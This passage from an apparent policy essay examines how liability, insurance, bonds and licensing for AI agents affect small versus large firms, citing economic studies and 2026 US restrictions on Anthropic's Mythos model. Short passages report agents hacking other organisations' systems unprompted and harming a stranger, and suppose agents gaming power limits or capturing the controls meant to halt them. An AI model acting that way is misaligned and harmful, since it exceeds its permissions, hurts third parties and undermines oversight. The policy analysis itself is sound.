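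The paper sets no threshold for how much power is too much. It suggests starting with research on power in human social networks, which would need new measures for agents that can copy themselves. Agents might learn to stay just below a known limit, so the researchers would keep some triggers for intervention secret and change them over time. SB 53, by contrast, directs officials to favour definitions that developers can apply to themselves before they start training. Secrecy may be reasonable for detecting collusion between agents, but a company cannot plan for an ownership limit it doesn't know.

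The limits would also apply only inside the market, so Google could comply with them and still own data centres, chips and frontier models outside it. Somebody would also have to run the market, including its register of identities and the controls that could halt its agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might capture these systems and disable them or use them as weapons. They recommend several independent overseers with the authority to intervene, but do not explain how to keep those overseers accountable.

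## Whether liability and licensing favour large firms

Requirements for bonds, insurance and licences can favour large firms even when the same rule applies to everyone. A $50,000 bond is a trivial expense for Google but may be more than a start-up has in the bank. Liability on its own can favour small firms instead, because a company with few assets has less to lose if it is sued.

### The judgment-proof problem

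The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard account of this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He explains that someone with $30,000 faces the same penalty from a $100,000 judgment as from a $30,000 one. A company deciding how careful to be therefore weighs the cost of care against either the harm it might cause or its own assets, whichever is smaller. Suppose it spends x on care, p(x) is the resulting chance of an accident, h is the harm and y is the company's assets. Society's total cost is x + p(x)h, but the company's is only x + p(x)y whenever y is less than h.

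Suppose a company's AI agents could do $100 million of damage to strangers, and precautions costing $300,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of that damage from 1% to 0.2%. The precautions would then prevent an expected $800,000 of damage a year. Under strict liability, a company that could pay the full $100 million would save that $800,000 in expected damages, so it would take the precautions. A company with only $2 million would save 0.8% of $2 million, or $16,000, so it would not. With these numbers, strict liability gives a company enough reason to take the precautions only if it has more than $37.5 million.

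The poorer company may also stay in business when it shouldn't. If it takes no care, it causes an expected $1 million of damage a year but expects to pay only $20,000, so a profit of $25,000 before damages is enough to keep it going. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

The problem is a little smaller under negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes no damages. In the example, a careful company would pay only the $300,000 for care, while a careless one would expect to lose 1% of its assets. Care therefore becomes cheaper once a company has more than $30 million in assets, instead of $37.5 million. For the company with $2 million, carelessness is still cheaper.

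Liability alone therefore gives poorly funded firms a cost advantage. In the example, a rich, careful company pays $500,000 a year for precautions and expected damages, while its poor, careless competitor pays $20,000. A rich company can get the same advantage by moving its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with almost no assets, although courts sometimes make the parent company pay.

Shavell considers several remedies. A government can extend liability to a richer party with some control over the company, such as the developer of the model behind an agent. This suits closed models better than open-weight ones, whose publishers cannot cut off a reckless customer. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose. Safety rules can require care directly, but companies that obey them still don't pay for the remaining harm, so too many may enter a dangerous business.

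### Requiring every operator to insure

Another remedy is to make every operator insure against the full $100 million. If the insurer can see whether a company takes care, a fair premium is $200,000 a year for a careful company and $1 million for a careless one. Spending $300,000 a year on care therefore saves any company $800,000 in premiums, however little it owns. But care and insurance together cost $500,000 a year, which is 50% of revenue for a company that takes in $1 million and 0.1% for one that takes in $500 million.

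If the insurer can't observe care, it has to charge every company the same premium. A fully insured company then has no financial reason to be careful, so the chance of damage goes back to 1% and the fair premium rises to $1 million, all of the small company's revenue. A company with something to lose could be less careful with insurance than without it. An insurer of AI agents could probably check whether the software has a spending limit or an approval step, but would find it harder to check whether the user reads each request before clicking "approve".

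Driving a small company out with a high premium isn't always bad. A fair premium equals the damage the company is expected to do, so a business that cannot cover it may be doing more harm than good. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) argues that the people wrongly excluded are those who would gain more from an activity than the harm they would cause, but cannot afford the premium. An example is a driver with little money, who cannot pay for insurance with the pleasure of driving. Shavell thinks firms have less of a problem because they may be able to borrow against future profits. A start-up selling AI agents would have to persuade a lender that it would make those profits.

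Premiums are also rarely fair in this strict sense. An insurer has to investigate each customer, and that cost raises the price above the expected loss. A company that no insurer will accept may have to deposit the whole sum in cash. If its capital costs 10% a year, a $1 million deposit costs it $100,000 annually even if nothing goes wrong.

So far the example has assumed that both companies pose the same risk. Suppose instead that risk is proportional to the number of agents, and that the large company runs 500,000 agents and the small one 1,000. The small company's chance of causing the $100 million harm is then one five-hundredth of the large one's, and its fair premium falls to $2,000 without care, or $400 with it. Spending $300,000 on care to prevent $1,600 of expected harm would waste money. An insurer would let the company pay the higher premium instead, but a licensing authority might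 still require it to spend the $300,000.

| Rule and risk | Yearly cost to a firm with $1 million in revenue | Yearly cost to a firm with $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance, same risk at both firms | $500,000 (50%) | $500,000 (0.1%) |
| Compulsory insurance, risk proportional to agents | $2,000 (0.2%) | $500,000 (0.1%) |
| Licence that requires $300,000 of care, plus insurance, risk proportional to agents | $300,400 (30%) | $500,000 (0.1%) |

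Compulsory insurance favours large firms mainly when much of the cost is the same for every firm. Mistaken bookings and payments probably grow roughly in proportion to the number of agents, but the risk of an engineered virus doesn't, because the teenager in Noah Smith's essay needs only one agent to make one.

A minimum-asset rule is cruder than insurance. In Shavell's example, a chemical plant could cause losses of several million dollars, but its expected losses are only about $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude companies that could easily pay for the expected harm. But an asset rule doesn't weaken a company's reasons for taking care, so it may work better than insurance where insurers cannot observe care.

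### Small firms in dangerous industries

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for judgment-proof firms in American industry, focusing on dangers such as workplace chemicals that cause disease many years after exposure. A large company can move the dangerous work to a small separate firm, which may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. They ran regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980 and found that greater exposure to liability tended to bring more small firms into hazardous industries. They link this to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s, which gave companies a reason to spin off dangerous activities.

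The early 1970s also brought new federal rules on workplace safety and pollution, whose effects are hard to separate from those of liability. Later evidence is less clear about the number of small firms. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied accidental releases of pollution in American states, some of which had made polluters strictly liable. Their data were state totals for 1987 to 1995, according to an earlier version of the study. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall. In states with strict liability, however, smaller firms were associated with more releases, which suggests that they may have specialised in riskier processes, though their number had not necessarily grown.

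Liability can therefore make an industry safer even if it pushes some dangerous work towards firms that cannot pay damages. Most harm from an AI agent appears within hours or days, so its operator has less time to disappear than a chemical firm did. But the operator also needs less time, because it can copy its software to a new company in an afternoon.

### Bonds for Texas oil wells

Texas offers a better test because its rule combined liability with compulsory cover and there are figures for both industry structure and safety. An oil company has to plug a well with cement when production ends, or the well may leak methane and contaminate groundwater. Many small operators went bankrupt before plugging their wells, leaving the state to pay. The state regulator, the Railroad Commission of Texas, began requiring bonds from all operators in 2002 to slow the growth in these "orphan" wells, according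 to its *History of the Railroad Commission 2000-2009*. An operator with up to ten wells could post a single $25,000 bond, while one with a hundred or more needed $250,000. The bond therefore came to $2,500 per well for a company with ten wells and $50 per well for one with 5,000.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used administrative records to measure what happened. Each operator came under the rule when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the regulator had assigned. Operators couldn't choose to comply later, so it was possible to compare bonded and unbonded companies in the same month. The online appendix gives the share of operators that left the industry in the year the rule took effect and the year before:

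| Size of operator | Left in the year before | Left in the year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The following year the overall exit rate fell to 5.5%, so the surge in exits lasted only one year. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had not changed its rule, and estimated that the bonds raised the exit rate by 7.5 percentage points. Most Texas operators were very small businesses. Four-fifths had annual revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars, and a fifth had less than $27,000.

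Production changed less than the number of companies. The smallest 80% of operators cut their output by about 5% when they became bonded. That year, operators in the three smallest groups transferred about 16% of their leases (the rights to drill in particular places), compared with 9% in adjacent years. The increase was larger for the most productive leases. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

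The industry also became safer. Companies leaving the business orphaned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts, or uncontrolled releases from wells, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs, or by 51% in the comparison with Louisiana. Blowouts are rare, so these estimates are less certain than the figures for exit.

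Some of the improvement came from better behaviour and some from the worst operators leaving. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, explains that insurers based premiums on a driller's safety record and ability to pay for environmental damage. Violations fell noticeably among small drillers but barely changed among large ones, and the small drillers with the worst records left the market. Concentration therefore accounted for part of the safety gain. But the bonds selected companies by risk as well as size, and a rule that simply closed the smallest firms might have done much less good.

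Texas has not solved the problem. Insurance Journal's *Low-Producing Oil Wells Cause Headaches for Texans* (2026) reports that the state had a record backlog of more than 11,000 orphan wells by April 2026. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* puts the possible cost of plugging and cleaning up the state's wells at $37.9 billion, against $565 million in bonds, or about 1.5% of the cost. Most operators therefore still have far less at stake than the harm they could leave behind.

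Large companies can also sell old wells to small ones. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, by Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, follows hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas, from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells change operator in a typical year, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, a 2026 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Wells that bring in little revenue are especially likely to be sold, often to smaller firms. Five years after a sale, a non-producing well is 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than one that never changed hands. Some sales make economic sense because a small firm with lower costs can keep an old well going for longer, but others let a rich company avoid the cost of cleaning up.

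AI agents resemble Texas wells in that many small operators can harm strangers and may be unable to pay. But bonds would be harder to use for agents. A well stays in one place, and the state knows who is licensed to operate it. Insurers also had decades of records on drilling accidents, but they have little experience with agents and might charge small operators high premiums as a result. A cautious insurer might prefer OpenAI's agents to better ones from an unknown company simply because it had more data on OpenAI's.

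### Compliance costs and approval before sale

Evidence from software suggests that a rule can hurt small developers even when it doesn't require a bond or licence. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as consent, and to let people see and delete the data companies hold on them. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a small company could in principle be fined many times its revenue.

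*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the entry of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, but the loss of new apps matters more because nobody could tell in advance which of them would have succeeded. It is hard to know exactly how much of the fall was due to GDPR, since the law affected developers worldwide and left no obvious comparison group.

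*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside suppliers of tools for advertising and measuring traffic. A week after GDPR took effect, the sites were using 15% fewer of these suppliers for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained larger shares. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. Because fewer companies collected visitors' data for a time, the rule may have improved privacy while also helping the largest collectors.

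GDPR is probably the best guide to how general duties would affect agent software. Agents, like apps, cost little to write, and a small team may have no lawyer. Websites dropped small suppliers partly because they might share responsibility for a supplier's mistakes, and businesses that were jointly liable for an agent might choose a well-known developer for the same reason. The study of websites also gives reason not to judge such a rule by its first few weeks.

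Drug regulation shows the effect of a much more expensive requirement. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere, Congress required American drug companies to prove that a new medicine worked before selling it. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, compared American companies with British ones to separate the effects of regulation from other changes in the industry. The smallest American firms became far less productive in research. Larger firms suffered much less, and they gained more from reduced competition than they lost.

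Even so, small biotechnology companies today find many new drugs, then sell or license them to bigger firms that can afford the trials. Approval for frontier models might work in a similar way, with small laboratories inventing methods and a few large companies paying for safety tests. This kind of approval would suit everyday agents poorly, because a developer may update an agent every week, whereas a drug's chemical formula doesn't change after approval. A trial lasting years would also cost more than most agent businesses could ever earn.

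### Licences to enter a market

Licensing can concentrate an industry far more than safety requirements justify if the licensing authority also decides whether the market needs another company. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to American interstate air travel from 1938. An applicant had to show that it was fit to fly the route and that "public convenience and necessity" required the service. Existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 the Board received 79 applications from companies seeking to start scheduled domestic service and approved none.

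Airlines that flew only within California or Texas didn't need the Civil Aeronautics Board's permission, and they charged much less than licensed airlines did on interstate routes of similar length. The difference had little to do with safety, which a separate body, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulated from 1958. Congress removed the Board's control over entry in 1978 and kept the safety rules. New airlines entered, fares fell and flying kept getting safer. Bankruptcies and mergers later concentrated the industry again, so open licensing doesn't guarantee many competitors.

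The Board is relevant mainly to proposals that would cap the number of frontier developers or let a regulator decide whether the country needs another one. Such a rule would give existing developers good reason to argue that no more are needed. The Board is a poor model for a safety licence that anybody can obtain by passing a test.

Occupational licences are closer to the proposal that individual agents should need a licence to make payments or sign contracts. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compared states that differ in which jobs require a licence. It found that licensing raised wages, reduced employment, and cut the total value that workers and consumers get from the occupation by an estimated 12%. Consumers were willing to pay more for licensed work, but this offset only about 80% of the increase in prices.

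This is the strongest evidence on whether licensing is worth its cost, but we can learn little from it about firm size. Each worker has to meet the training requirements, so a company with a thousand electricians has to employ a thousand licensed people. A developer, however, could license one agent and run a million copies. A $100,000 fee would come to ten cents per copy for that developer and $1,000 per copy for a company that ran a hundred. Charging a fee for each copy would remove the larger developer's advantage, provided the authority could count the copies.

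### Shared liability for nuclear accidents

Even large companies could not solve nuclear power's version of the judgment-proof problem alone. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would provide only $60 million of cover for each reactor. The government promised another $500 million, and the Act capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Without the cap, electricity companies and their suppliers were unwilling to build.

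Reactor owners have since taken over most of the government's share. Owners now carry $500 million of private insurance on each large reactor. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the other reactors also have to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor in yearly instalments. With about 95 reactors, the total is around $16 billion. A company with one reactor therefore pays a tenth as much as a company with ten. The scheme also gives every owner a reason to care how safely the others operate.

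Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, well within the American limit on liability, but a worse accident might exceed it. The Japanese government has estimated the costs of the Fukushima disaster at well over $100 billion, several times the American limit. The limit is therefore a subsidy to anyone who runs a reactor, because victims would depend on Congress for help with damage above it, and the companies would have no further financial reason to prevent that damage.

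A pool like this would suit frontier developers better than small operators of agents. There are few frontier developers, the government knows who they are, and the harm they might cause is too large for any one insurer. But a pool needs many members or very large contributions. If five developers each promised $160 million, they would raise $800 million, less than the $1 billion in damage that counts as a catastrophe under California's SB 53. To match the nuclear pool, they would have to promise about $3 billion each, which a new competitor might not be able to afford. Ten thousand small operators could match it by promising $1.6 million each, though many of them would be unable to pay when the money was due.

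### When weak rules help the developer

Safety rules can also move costs from large companies to small ones. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer of a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer decides how much to invest in safety, and the specialist can then invest more. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

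A simple version with an even split shows how a rule can backfire. Revenue is twice the product's final safety level, so each company earns 1 for each unit of safety. Each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, because adding more would cost it more than it earned. The final level is 1 and each company makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose the government requires specialists, but not developers, to sell products with a safety level of at least 0.9. The developer can add no safety itself, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. The specialist pays 0.9² = 0.81 to meet the requirement and earns 0.9, leaving a profit of 0.09, which is still better than giving up. The developer earns 0.9 and pays nothing. The product is less safe than it was without the rule, the developer's profit has risen by a fifth, and the specialist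 has lost almost all of its profit.

The result is different when the rules cover both companies. If the developer must add at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, each company adds 0.6 at a cost of 0.36 and makes a profit of 0.84. The product is safer and both companies earn more than without regulation. Neither would invest that much alone, because half of the benefit would go to the other.

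In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies bargain over the split after the government announces the rule, so a specialist might demand a larger share in return for doing more of the work. They still find that weak rules on specialists backfire in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would otherwise have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. The model is theoretical and assumes that customers pay more for safety. That is reasonable for a medical tool whose errors hurt the buyer's own patients, but less so for Andrew's agent, which harmed a stranger to benefit its user. The model also has only one developer, whereas a specialist with several to choose from could leave one that stopped investing in safety.

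Still, the arrangement it describes is common in the market for agents, where thousands of small businesses adapt models from a few large developers. A rule that covered only these businesses might appear to protect them from the burdens of frontier regulation while giving them more of the work.

Large developers may also avoid liability because nobody can prove what went wrong. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that controls much of the evidence about its own AI system and a customer that would find it expensive to switch vendors. The customer has little reason to monitor the system if it cannot credibly threaten to leave, so the vendor meets the visible requirements, such as documentation, and does less to prevent harm. In an example with invented numbers, a system with a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing still has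 a 37% chance when switching is very expensive. Cheaper switching reduces this to 27%, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. The example illustrates how a wealthy company can be almost as hard to deter as one with no money.

Burnat and Davidson find that liability works without the vendor's evidence if it depends on the harm itself. Strict liability comes close to this, although a victim still has to show which system caused the harm. Strict liability would put pressure on a developer that can afford to pay damages, but it wouldn't have much effect on a small operator without insurance or a bond.

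## What restrictions on AI have done to access so far

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government restricted some of the most capable AI models, which gives early evidence of what such restrictions do. Most of the restrictions limited who could use a model but did not limit how much autonomy users could give it. A company with access could let the model work through its software for hours without approving each step, and a company without access could give the same freedom to an agent built on an older model. US federal rules aimed at agents themselves are mostly bills and drafts, many of which concern who pays when an agent does harm.

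### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to organisations that would use the model to repair their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, most of them large technology companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Google. The others include the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

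On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also reports that the first group had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

Anthropic's stated reason was to give defenders a head start. It expected many other AI companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The choice of partners fits that reason, because a repair to Linux, for example, protects every hospital and shop that runs it, even if they have never used Mythos.

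Far fewer organisations got access to the model than benefited from these repairs. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Its programme had reached about 200 organisations, or at most 0.1% of that number. The selection also favoured very large companies and famous open-source projects, because they own most products with 100 million users. Google qualified, although it builds competing models. One attack could ruin a start-up that sells payroll software to 500 businesses, but such a start-up would be unlikely to qualify.

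Organisations outside the programme could scan software with Claude Security, which uses Anthropic's public models, and trusted security teams could ask for some of the tools the partners used. But some outsiders may also have had more work to do. For example, a volunteer who maintains a small open-source program may receive a list of flaws from a company that has Mythos and have to repair them without it. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws now takes longer than finding them.

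### The June shutdown

Anthropic made the April decision itself. A few weeks later, the White House asked it not to widen access, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* discusses. Officials worried that the wrong people might use the model's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government. The second concern was about the government's own supply as a customer more than about misuse, and the government was also helping to decide who else could buy.

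The White House had no specific legal power to block the model. Anthropic could in theory have refused the request, but its relations with the administration were already poor. The June expansion followed what the company called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and others. The request may therefore have delayed the expansion by about a month, though Anthropic might have needed some of that time anyway.

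Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, which Roll Call reporter Allison Mollenkamp describes as establishing voluntary federal reviews of new models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos but for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A week earlier, the company had written that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for such a release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

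On 12 June the government issued an export control directive, and both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 went offline. Export controls limit the supply of goods and technology to foreigners. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the directive restricted only foreign users, and Anthropic cut off everyone to avoid the risk of breaking it. Anthropic's announcement, however, describes a directive to suspend all access. If American Action Forum is right, Americans lost the models because Anthropic had no safe way to exclude only foreigners at short notice.

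Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government told Anthropic that it could restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts their number at more than 100 and writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that the commerce secretary's letter listed them in an appendix. Fable 5 stayed offline until 30 June, when the government lifted the directive.

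The public had Fable 5 for three days, then lost it for 18. The immediate losses were probably modest, because customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and few businesses could have come to depend on a new model in three days. The organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws went two weeks without Anthropic's strongest security model. Businesses also learned that a model could become unavailable overnight, which is a reason to keep a second supplier.

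For the last four days of June, a government list determined who could use Mythos 5. This clearly concentrated capability, even though the model's ownership didn't change. But the directive took away one leading company's best products while its competitors kept selling theirs, so it didn't favour the largest developers. Zvi observes that the restrictions applied only at the frontier, and that an American company with models as capable as China's could do more or less what it wanted. The administration also asked OpenAI, another leader, to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

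### An informal licence

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime" after the White House's first request to Anthropic. In his newsletter after the June directive, he compared it to the sudden arrival of drug regulation. In his analogy, America has a large pharmaceutical industry and no drug licences, and its officials boast about the lack of rules. One company warns that its new cancer drug is lethal at slightly too high a dose, and restricts it to approved patients. The government responds by inviting companies to share their safety data voluntarily. Within weeks, the country goes from no licensing to a system so strict that experts cannot make sense of it. The actual export directive came ten days after the voluntary reviews.

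Ball accepts that the security problems are real. According to Zvi's summary, he objects that the White House did not know what its rules would be and would refuse permission until it did. Few officials setting the standard understood AI. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that tests models, was under a stop-work order for most of the episode. Ball also argues that restricted access to frontier AI is incompatible with a democratic republic. He would release models widely with overly cautious safeguards, then adjust them as problems appeared.

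An informal licence can be harder for a newcomer to get than a formal one. If the rule is written, a company can read the conditions, work out the cost and apply. Otherwise, it needs to know which officials to call and what worries them, and a start-up may have nobody who knows this. Size didn't protect Anthropic either, because the outcome depended on its relationship with the administration.

The newsletter Transformer agrees that the White House acted badly but defends government involvement. It argues that a private company should not decide alone who gets Mythos's capabilities, which appeared to matter to national security. Zvi adds a reason to restrict access even when most users are honest. If attackers and defenders receive the same model on the same day, attackers can do a great deal of damage before defenders finish fixing their systems. Skilled people have mostly preferred to work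 for defenders, but AI reduces the need for skill, so a criminal group could expand as fast as its money allowed.

This argument supports giving defenders a better model first, as Project Glasswing did. It supports the first two weeks of the June shutdown much less, because the directive took Mythos 5 from defenders too. Restoring the model to infrastructure operators on 26 June fits better, although only American organisations were on that list.

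Congress could replace these improvised decisions with law. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would override state laws on AI development for three years. In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The government had improvised that power in June, and the draft would make it explicit.

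A statute would not necessarily make the licensing authority independent. In late June the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss the heads of most federal agencies at will. Zvi quotes Ben Rossen, who warns that Congress therefore could not protect the heads of a frontier-model licensing commission from dismissal. A published standard would still give a rejected company a basis for challenging the decision in court, which Anthropic largely lacked in June.

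### Who would pay for an agent's mistakes

The White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules for agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would be more effective, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But it is unsettled whether current law holds the creators or the people who instruct an agent liable.

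Criminal law is poorly suited to break-ins by AI agents because it usually depends on intent. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prosecutors must show that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. For *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) interviewed lawyers about cases in which a developer's agents had broken into other organisations' systems without being asked to. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring charges under the Act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks a developer could plead ignorance only the first time, because after several break-ins it knows what its agents can do.

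Civil law is more flexible. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could apply to agents. He still wanted Congress to make developers strictly liable (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

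The AI Agent Accountability Act, one of two proposals from the autumn of 2026 that would settle part of the question, would amend the US hacking law to cover agents. Its sponsors are the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), the bill sets separate tests for the people who run agents and the companies that develop them. An operator would face civil and criminal liability for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. Federal and state attorneys general could enforce the law.

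The scope of liability depends on the exact wording. Roll Call, which covered the plan before the senators published it, described liability for "reckless" design, and recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk. "Should have known" is closer to negligence, so it would also cover a developer that carelessly failed to test its agent. Frontier developers would find it hard to claim ignorance under either test, because they measure their models' hacking skills and often publish the results. A small company that adapts another developer's model to answer customers' emails could claim ignorance more plausibly.

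Representative Trahan's discussion draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), is stricter towards developers because it would hold them responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that third parties would find it easier to sue. The person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list was such a third party, with no contract with Anthropic or Andrew. But even strict liability requires a harm that a court will compensate, and a missed exercise class might not be one.

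The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. If a defective product causes death, injury, property damage or loss of personal data, the manufacturer must pay compensation, even if it was careful. The victim still has to prove the defect, but a court can presume one if the company withholds evidence or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This would help victims suing a developer that controls all the evidence about its own model. Only individuals can claim, so a business would need to rely on other law if an agent damaged its systems.

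| Rule | Who could have to pay | What must be shown | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing US law | Unsettled for agents | Usually carelessness or a defect; intent for hacking crimes | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators | Weak safeguards and knowledge of the danger (developers); knowing use of a reckless agent (operators) | Senate proposal, October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Developers | Harm from an agent, even with reasonable care | House discussion draft, October 2026 |
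| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defect that harmed an individual | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

Reports differ on whether the Senate proposal has been introduced. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described only plans to do so. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

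### What these rules would do to small firms and open models

Making AI developers liable for harm their models cause could help small businesses that build on those models. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that frontier companies use their contracts to push liability onto smaller firms, which can't properly test or fix the underlying model. The group's model legislation would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm. A start-up selling a booking agent would then have less reason to fear paying for a flaw that only OpenAI or Anthropic could have found. The developer would probably pass on some of the cost through higher prices, but spread it across all its customers.

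An earlier Senate bill shows how such a rule could also favour the largest developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would make deployers liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports that in other cases a deployer could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and solvent.

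Suppose that two start-ups sell identical booking agents, one built on a model from OpenAI and the other on an open-weight model from a small foreign laboratory. If both agents cause the same damage, the first start-up can name OpenAI, a rich American developer, and leave the case. The second may have to pay, because a court cannot easily reach the laboratory or because the laboratory has no money. A cautious start-up would therefore choose OpenAI even if the other model were better. The rule protects victims from judgment-proof developers by giving customers a reason to avoid such developers, which also makes it harder for a new developer to find customers.

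Under the Hawley–Murphy proposal, a court would also have to decide whether an open-weight model's safeguards are reasonable when users can remove them. If it decided that they were not, a developer might have to offer any model with strong hacking skills only through a controlled service. The bill would then restrict access to models, even though it is about hacking by agents and contains no licensing requirement.

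The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a volunteer who publishes an agent for free, but it may not protect a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid service. The directive also lets a larger manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product agree in advance not to recover its losses from that company. Victims still receive compensation, and the company with more money bears the cost.

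Some American proposals deal with agents without relying on liability. A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would set security standards for companies to follow (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, would create a registry of agents at the Federal Trade Commission (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). It is also meant to increase competition. In its summary, *AI AGENT Act* (2026), Warner's office argues for real choice among agents, "to avoid a market dominated by a few major players". A registry could identify who is responsible for an agent without limiting who may have one, as long as registration stays cheap.

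### How quickly the restricted capability spreads

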